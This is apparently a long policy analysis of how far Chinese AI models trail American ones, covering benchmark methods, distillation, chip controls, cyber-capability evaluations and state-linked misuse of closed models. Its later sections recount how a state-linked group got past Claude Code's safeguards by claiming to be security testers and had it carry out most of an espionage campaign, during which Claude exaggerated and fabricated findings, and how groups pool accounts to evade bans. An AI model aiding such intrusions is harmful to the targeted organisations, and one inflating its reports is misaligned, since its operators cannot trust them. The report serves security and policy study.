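Tests produce scores, so analysts have to convert them into dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a method from school exams. It assumes that the chance of model $i$ solving task $j$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

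$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots each model's ability against its release date. The backward gap is the horizontal distance from the Chinese model to the American trend line.

### What the tests showed in 2026

In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in CAISI's evaluation.

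| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

Of these five tests, DeepSeek did worst on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private, and ARC-AGI-2, whose makers keep its puzzles private. It may have done better on the public tests because it trained on similar material, although it was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on a hacking test that CAISI built from an existing cybersecurity platform. The mathematics test is also too easy to separate these models. Across all the tests, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek at 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success.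 GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady one. In its text, CAISI says only that America tends to lead by about eight months. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. But most outsiders can't check the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results, because the tasks are private.

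The eight-month figure is consistent with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and shows that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But earlier in 2026, Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the gap might be widening.

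In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to show that China had caught up with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was "gone". Moonshot reported that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 tests, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world.

scaling01 calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's, based on a preliminary score. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. So Moonshot had roughly caught up in programming, but not in every area.

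By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A company's gap with the leading models is smallest on the day it releases a model. If it is five months behind at release and releases nothing for the next six months, it ends up eleven months behind, though another Chinese company may have released something better by then.

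After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the company's gap with US rivals at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This compares scores on a test called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model got 81.1 and Anthropic's got 83.4. Nobody can convert the percentage into months without knowing how long American developers took to gain those last two points.

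In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of up to nine months, which would be a sharp increase from the three to six months that Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* had reported that autumn. A backward gap can grow by at most one month per month, even if the rival stops improving altogether. Anthropic announced its new defences against distillation in October, and the US restricted rented chips only in November, so these measures could not yet have added three months, and the nine-month figure is a forecast of their effect.

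### Models that the public cannot test

All these measurements date a capability from the day a company releases the model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the defenders in Project Glasswing got it on 7 April. On 9 June the public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index. A ranking based on public releases would therefore date that level of ability three and a half months late.

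ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, and says Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly. China's government could also have a secret model that no ranking includes. But training one better than K3 would take a great many chips, and China is short of them.

Withholding a new model mostly affects the forward gap. Mythos Preview raises the level that China has to reach, but it hardly changes the estimate of when American models passed K3's level, because K3 was far weaker. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos in late December 2026 if it kept up its recent pace. The slower trend across all the leading Chinese models gives March 2027. Counted from April, the forward gap is between 8.6 and 11 months, about twice K3's backward gap. In August, IFP expected that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model of Mythos's level widely by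 the end of the year.

### Why a capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how rivals can keep matching old models without ever catching the leader. As Toner observed, reaching a fixed level of capability costs less every year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. But they also describe a performance effect, in which the same savings let every developer train a better model for the same money, so the developer with the most computing power still gets each new capability first.

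A little arithmetic shows what this means for the lag. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much computing power as its rival, and the computing needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of $f$ each year. If the rival's own computing power stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level after

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln f} \text{ months}$$

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year. In twelve months, the rival will be able to train everything the leader can train today. If the leader still has ten times as much computing power by then, the rival will still be a year behind.

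Nobody knows $f$ very precisely. IFP thinks the efficiency of training may be rising at least tenfold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a factor of 60, which would cut the twelve months to less than seven. A commenter replied that the result depends on models like Grok 3, whose developer made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computing, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison.

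Followers also save money on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to the final training of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a rival who learns which ones worked can skip many of the others.

Followers still have to work out a lot for themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training. Copying an idea also takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

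### Where the estimate of 13 months comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP assumes that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares that effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

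These figures fit the formula above if each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, or 13 months, and a factor of 4 is two doublings, or 6.5 months. The computing power needed for a given level would then fall about thirteenfold a year. The table shows the lead in months at this rate for different values of the American advantage and of copying.

| American advantage in computing | No copying | Copying worth 2 times the chips | Copying worth 4 times | Copying worth 8 times |
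|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 21.6 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 11.8 |

Tests find a lead of four to eight months, which fits several of these combinations. A 16-fold advantage gives 6.5 months if copying is worth four times the chips, and a tenfold advantage gives 7.5 months if copying is worth only twice the chips. One therefore can't tell from the present gap how much distillation matters.

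IFP used a tenfold advantage in its August report, which put the American lead at eight months and cited an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. The lead without distillation would then be about 15 months, well above the 10.8 in the table, so the two IFP estimates can't share the same assumptions.

The estimate of how much copying helps is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch found that distilling R1 cut the computing its student models needed by a factor of several on graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test. Epoch tentatively guesses that across a broad range of skills the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold, which is consistent with IFP's factor of four. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan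 Times. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's answers give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but doubts that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress.

The rest of the estimate is also uncertain. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader saves China more than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers can also buy training data and practice tasks a few months after American companies do, at a much lower price. A government could also pool its companies' chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a single Chinese project with 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The formula would convert an American advantage that small into only two or three months.

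### What a 90% cut in extraction would change

If the benefit of distillation were proportional to the amount of data, a 90% cut would remove 90% of the 6.5 months and leave China about 12 months behind. But the biggest campaigns collected more data than a developer could easily use. Cutting MiniMax's estimated 130 to 325 billion tokens by 90% leaves 13 to 33 billion, which is still two to five times what DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. A 99% cut would hurt much more, because it would leave only a fifth to a half of R1's amount. Anthropic's reported reduction of 90% to 99% includes both cases.

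It also covers only Anthropic's models, and Chinese developers still have all the data they had already collected. The new defences should matter most for capabilities that first appeared after October, since the old data contain no examples of them.

Even a complete end to distillation would widen the lag only slowly. If it halved the pace of Chinese progress, a 6.5-month gap would take another 13 months to double. An intelligence service might notice less difference than a company would, because Epoch expects distillation to save much more for anyone who wants only a few narrow skills.

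### Chip limits and the states that download Chinese models

American chip limits have had less effect than America's lead in manufacturing would suggest. According to IFP, controls on chipmaking equipment have helped the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but the American advantage in chips available for use is only about tenfold. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally and smuggle others. They may also use front companies to have chips made at foreign factories.

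Their largest source of computing power is rented servers. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Moonshot expects that losing all its rented Nvidia chips would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November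 2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that closing every loophole in the controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools could give the US a lead of years. The formula suggests this would be hard. If the rule halved China's computing power, the lead would grow by about three months. For a two-year lead, the US would need about 170 times China's computing power, even with no copying.

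The rule also affects states that don't train leading models. North Korea, for example, can download K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish 11 days after announcing it. North Korea's lag is therefore close to that of the best Chinese open-weight models, which the UK's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months. If Moonshot releases a new model only once a year, North Korea has to wait for it too, unless another developer publishes something as good.

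Chip limits do much less to stop such a state from running a model it has already downloaded. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and smugglers can move 20 chips far more easily than the thousands that training requires. Chip limits would still hinder a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that, for training, export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single project.

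Epoch observed in April that Alibaba, whose models these states can download, seemed to be keeping more of its models closed. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same, China would be no further behind, but North Korea's lag would grow by a month every month until somebody published a better model.

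## Whether dangerous capabilities carry over to the surrogate

A surrogate can match a closed model at everyday programming and still be much worse at breaking into computers. Kimi K3 had this weakness in July 2026. Filters on American models may have contributed, but the evidence is thin. A month later, another Chinese company more than doubled its model's score on hacking tasks by training it more on them.

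### How Kimi K3 did as a hacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (2026) jointly tested how well K3 could attack computers, and published the test just after K3 topped a programming leaderboard.

One part of the test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. A model has to turn a known flaw into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. The 41 flaws come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each task has 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes on the target, and the score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches.

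The other part, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
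| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American ExploitBench average is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's 32% is all for partial progress, since it never took full control of the target. A model averaging one success in 20 tries would still score zero out of 41 about one time in eight, so K3 may be able to take full control occasionally. K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best public US models did so six and seven times.

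The testers turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. The last column therefore shows what the developers, or a thief, could do with the models, and an ordinary customer would have received much less help. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Its one success shows only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

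### Whether filters kept the skill out of K3

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits, and K3 would have learned Claude's ordinary skills but not its advanced hacking skills. If this is right, filters are a very good defence, because a provider can sell ordinary answers without passing on the dangerous skill.

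Nobody outside Moonshot knows what the company trained K3 on, and Moonshot denies having distilled the model. K3's results could also have come about without any filters.

The gap looks much smaller when measured in time. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached step 16 of the same network attack on average, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, reached step 22. K3 reached step 17 in July, so it was about five months behind, roughly the same as its lag on Epoch AI's general index. American models had improved at hacking unusually fast that spring, so a normal lag produced a very large difference in scores.

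Small differences in reliability also add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while a model at 98.7% would finish about two in three. But TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 was also well behind on very hard mathematics, which Anthropic's hacking filters don't block. It may be weaker at hard problems of every kind, even if this doesn't show up in the easier programming tests.

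Moonshot may also have put little effort into K3's hacking ability, since most of its customers want help with ordinary work. A shortage of chips would make that choice more likely, because training a model to carry out long attacks takes a lot of computing power. The evaluation was also preliminary, as AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how K3 was hosted and estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. More testing might change the gap between 32% and 76%, but it probably wouldn't close it.

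CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June, are evidence against the filter explanation. If filters were depriving Chinese developers of data on hacking, one would expect the model's hacking ability to lag further behind than its overall ability. CAISI found the reverse: the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

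The filter explanation could still be right. Zhipu may have copied less from Claude than Moonshot did, and it released GLM-5.2 only a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strict classifiers. But Moonshot had only about five weeks with Fable 5 before it announced K3, so much of whatever it took from Claude probably also came from earlier models.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, is better evidence. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4% two months earlier, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu attributes all of the model's gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. This is plausible because a program can check whether an exploit works.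 Zhipu might still have used another company's model to write the practice tasks, but a developer that cannot get exploits from Claude evidently has another way to teach a model to write them.

### An experiment that would decide it

Anthropic or OpenAI could settle the question by training three copies of one base model. The first would learn from a closed model's answers with the filters on, and the second from its answers to the same requests with the filters off. The third would not learn from another model's answers. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning, including practice at building exploits.

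The researchers would test both copies before and after the reinforcement learning, on exploits and on equally hard problems that no filter blocks, such as mathematics. If the first copy kept up with the second in mathematics but was still far behind it in exploits after the reinforcement learning, the filters would be working. If the reinforcement learning removed the difference, the filters would only force an attacker to do that extra training. The experiment is feasible, since OpenAI has run a similar comparison to measure how much hidden reasoning helps a student model.

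Outsiders can look for weaker signs of whether the filters work. If they do, Chinese models should have fallen further behind in hacking than in mathematics after Fable 5's classifiers arrived in June. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement suggests they haven't, but it is only one model.

There is hardly any evidence on whether dangerous biological capabilities carry over to the surrogate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so GLM-5.2 may comply with requests for help with a biological weapon without being able to give useful help.

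### The lag in hacking ability

AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, covers only hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the range comes from two kinds of test.

On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. If the problem was planning, a state's hackers could help by taking over that part.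 AISI did little to improve the open models' performance, so a determined attacker might get slightly better results from them than AISI did.

AISI warned that the shorter lag was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 soon repeated at least part of them. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic ran each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks ten times. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of the 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

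GLM-5.3 looked weaker in other tests. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The article also reports the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after being told not to. This is a reason for caution about its ExploitBench score, since the flaws it had to exploit in that test are public.

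For simpler targets, there may be no gap between open and closed models. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in web applications built for its test, so no model could have seen them already. The open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM found 86% per run. The company didn't test any of Anthropic's models. A state may therefore lose little by using an open model to break into an ordinary website, though it would lose more if the target were Chrome.

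### Restricted release and Claude Mythos Preview

A filter has to pick out dangerous requests from millions of harmless ones. A developer can avoid that problem by letting no outsider use the model, and outsiders then cannot distill it either. In practice, developers usually give some outsiders access because they want defenders to benefit.

Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was made for general use, but Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it expected other models to gain the same ability soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In AISI's tests, it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding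 in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic first gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. On the day of the announcement, members of a private Discord group also gained access, without authorization. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in an earlier breach. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

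The group used the model but did not get its weights. A state could have used the same kind of access to collect answers for training. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and concluded that China must already have got in. He offered no evidence for this, but his point about numbers is sound, because a spy needs only one of those people. Anthropic has since widened access by letting security teams apply to use newer Mythos models, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. More defenders can now use the models, but Anthropic has more people to vet and watch.

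Anthropic did not remain the only company with this hacking ability for long, despite restricting its model's release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By June, a version of GPT-5.5 made for security work was beating Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would initially limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

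GLM-5.3 arrived in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks to work on safety. Nearly five months therefore passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a downloadable model that came close to it on ExploitBench. No public evidence suggests that Zhipu had access to Mythos Preview. If it didn't, restricted release prevented distillation, and Zhipu nearly caught up by training its own model.

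*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many computers stay unpatched for a while. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an exploit when it starts from the patch. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Zhipu's model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that it combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, and that this cost $20.40. A state can therefore benefit from a restricted model's discoveries without using the model, if it attacks before computer owners install the patches.

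### Withholding a discovery as well as the model

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and withheld what their models had found. While testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

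Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks that Mythos Preview helped find on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help.

The December findings cannot leak through an API if the companies keep both the models and the results private. But rivals learned from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and they have less to search because it ruled out the newer standards. A government with good mathematicians and a strong model of its own could look for the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The US National Security Agency had asked them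 to suspend the research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

Replacing cryptography takes much longer than repairing a browser. The two companies had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If rivals are as far behind in mathematics as in hacking, they could have comparable models at about the same time. Many organisations with fewer engineers will probably still be using the old cryptography then. A state can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it finds the weakness, so switching before then won't protect the messages it has already recorded.

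## What state-linked attackers use in practice

Anthropic and Google keep finding hackers working for China or Russia among the users of Claude and Gemini. These hackers would have little reason to use closed models if surrogates had made those models irrelevant to states. Other state bodies run DeepSeek and Qwen, or retrain open-weight models, and no provider can see that use. Outsiders can't tell which kind of use is more common.

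### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group slightly more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

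The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that carries out programming tasks by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person needed two to ten minutes to review the results and let it continue. The group mostly used free security tools that anyone can download, so Claude's main contribution was labour. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check everything.

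The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This worked for a while, until the persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. By then the group had apparently given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a network, so the warnings probably did more good than the bans.

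GTG-1002 could have used R1, which DeepSeek had published eight months earlier. The group still went to the trouble of getting access to Claude and deceiving it, even though Anthropic does not accept customers in China. This suggests that the group found Claude more useful than the models it could have run itself.

Using a closed model let the group attack those 30 organisations sooner, but the campaign might have been possible later without Claude. If the group was using the best model of the time, the AI Security Institute's estimate that open models lag by six to ten months implies that an open model about as good would have arrived between March and July 2026.

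### State-linked users in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The clearest case involving a state is that of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones. It used Claude at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

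Another group in the same report, GTG-10007, is less clearly linked to a state. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material such as American military documents. Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collecting matched state priorities, but does not say the students worked for the government. The group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on Chinese victims, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service.

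Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Their filters may explain this, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months by the end of August and was offline for 18 days of that time. The finding also means that a Russian espionage group did all this with Claude models that were not Anthropic's best.

Google has found state-linked users from more countries. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. A Chinese group, APT27, used Gemini to help write software that probably managed a network for hiding where its attacks came from. A later Google report described an Iranian group, APT42, that used Gemini and other AI tools to research targets, find their email addresses and translate messages,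 according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

Much of this use is ordinary research and office work. CyberScoop notes that in nearly all the cases in Google's February report, state-sponsored groups used Gemini as one tool among many. Iran could probably translate a message almost as well with a downloaded model. Google's cases are therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's that a state gains much from a closed model, although they show that years of bans have not deterred these groups.

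Convenience may explain some of it. An expert cited in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers still favour Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models take expertise and computing power to run. The expert was talking about hackers in general, and the Chinese government has plenty of expertise and computing power. But a small team working for that government may not have its own advanced chips, particularly when Chinese developers are short of them too. Such a team might find it easier to buy an account through a reseller than to ask its superiors for computing power.

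Some state-linked groups have put effort into keeping their access to closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a Chinese group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a relay to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another, UNC6201, tried to use a program that registers paid accounts automatically. This effort suggests that the groups find closed models useful. These tools also make a ban less disruptive, since a group that loses its Claude accounts can switch to Gemini.

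### Use that no provider can see

CNAS reports that China's security bodies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. Its examples include the system built with the army's psychological warfare unit. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compared four Chinese developers and found documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties between the state and MiniMax or Moonshot. Most documented cases of government bodies building these models into their systems date from 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek's R1 had brought China close to the American frontier. Officials seem to have adopted Chinese models once they were good enough, though R1's fame and free availability may have mattered as much.

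Most of this use is not hacking, and choosing a model is easier for a surveillance system. Such a system handles secret data every day for years, so a ministry cannot let it depend on an American company that might ban the account. The ministry would presumably choose DeepSeek even if Claude were much better. We can therefore infer little from its choice about which model a hacker would want for a single attempt on a well-defended target.

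The evidence on Russia is more relevant. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-weight models to suit their intelligence needs, instead of developing their own from scratch. These models are full surrogates, altered by people who work for or alongside a state. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it may have sources that no AI company has.

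Together with GTG-20006, this means that Russian hackers use both closed and open-weight models. They may have done so for some time. In November 2025, Google reported on malware that queries an AI model while it runs. Some of this malware was linked to Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069. The models included Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*.

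The NCSC also warned in November of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined automated testing tools made for defenders with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC did not attribute the attacks to states, and the weaknesses involved were simple. Against such targets, attackers seem to use open models and resold closed ones interchangeably.

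The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects states and criminals to use AI more to speed up and extend their existing methods than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A six-month-old model is good enough for much of this work.

### Why the reports cannot give a share

The number of publicly reported cases alone doesn't show whether a country's hackers use closed models occasionally or for most of their AI-assisted operations. Suppose they run 100 such operations a year. If 20 use closed models and the providers catch half of those, the public learns of ten. If 80 use closed models and the providers catch one in eight, the public also learns of ten.

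Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only how people used Claude, but thought the case probably reflected how attackers used other leading models too. That guess is reasonable for other closed models, but much less reliable for a model on a Russian government server.

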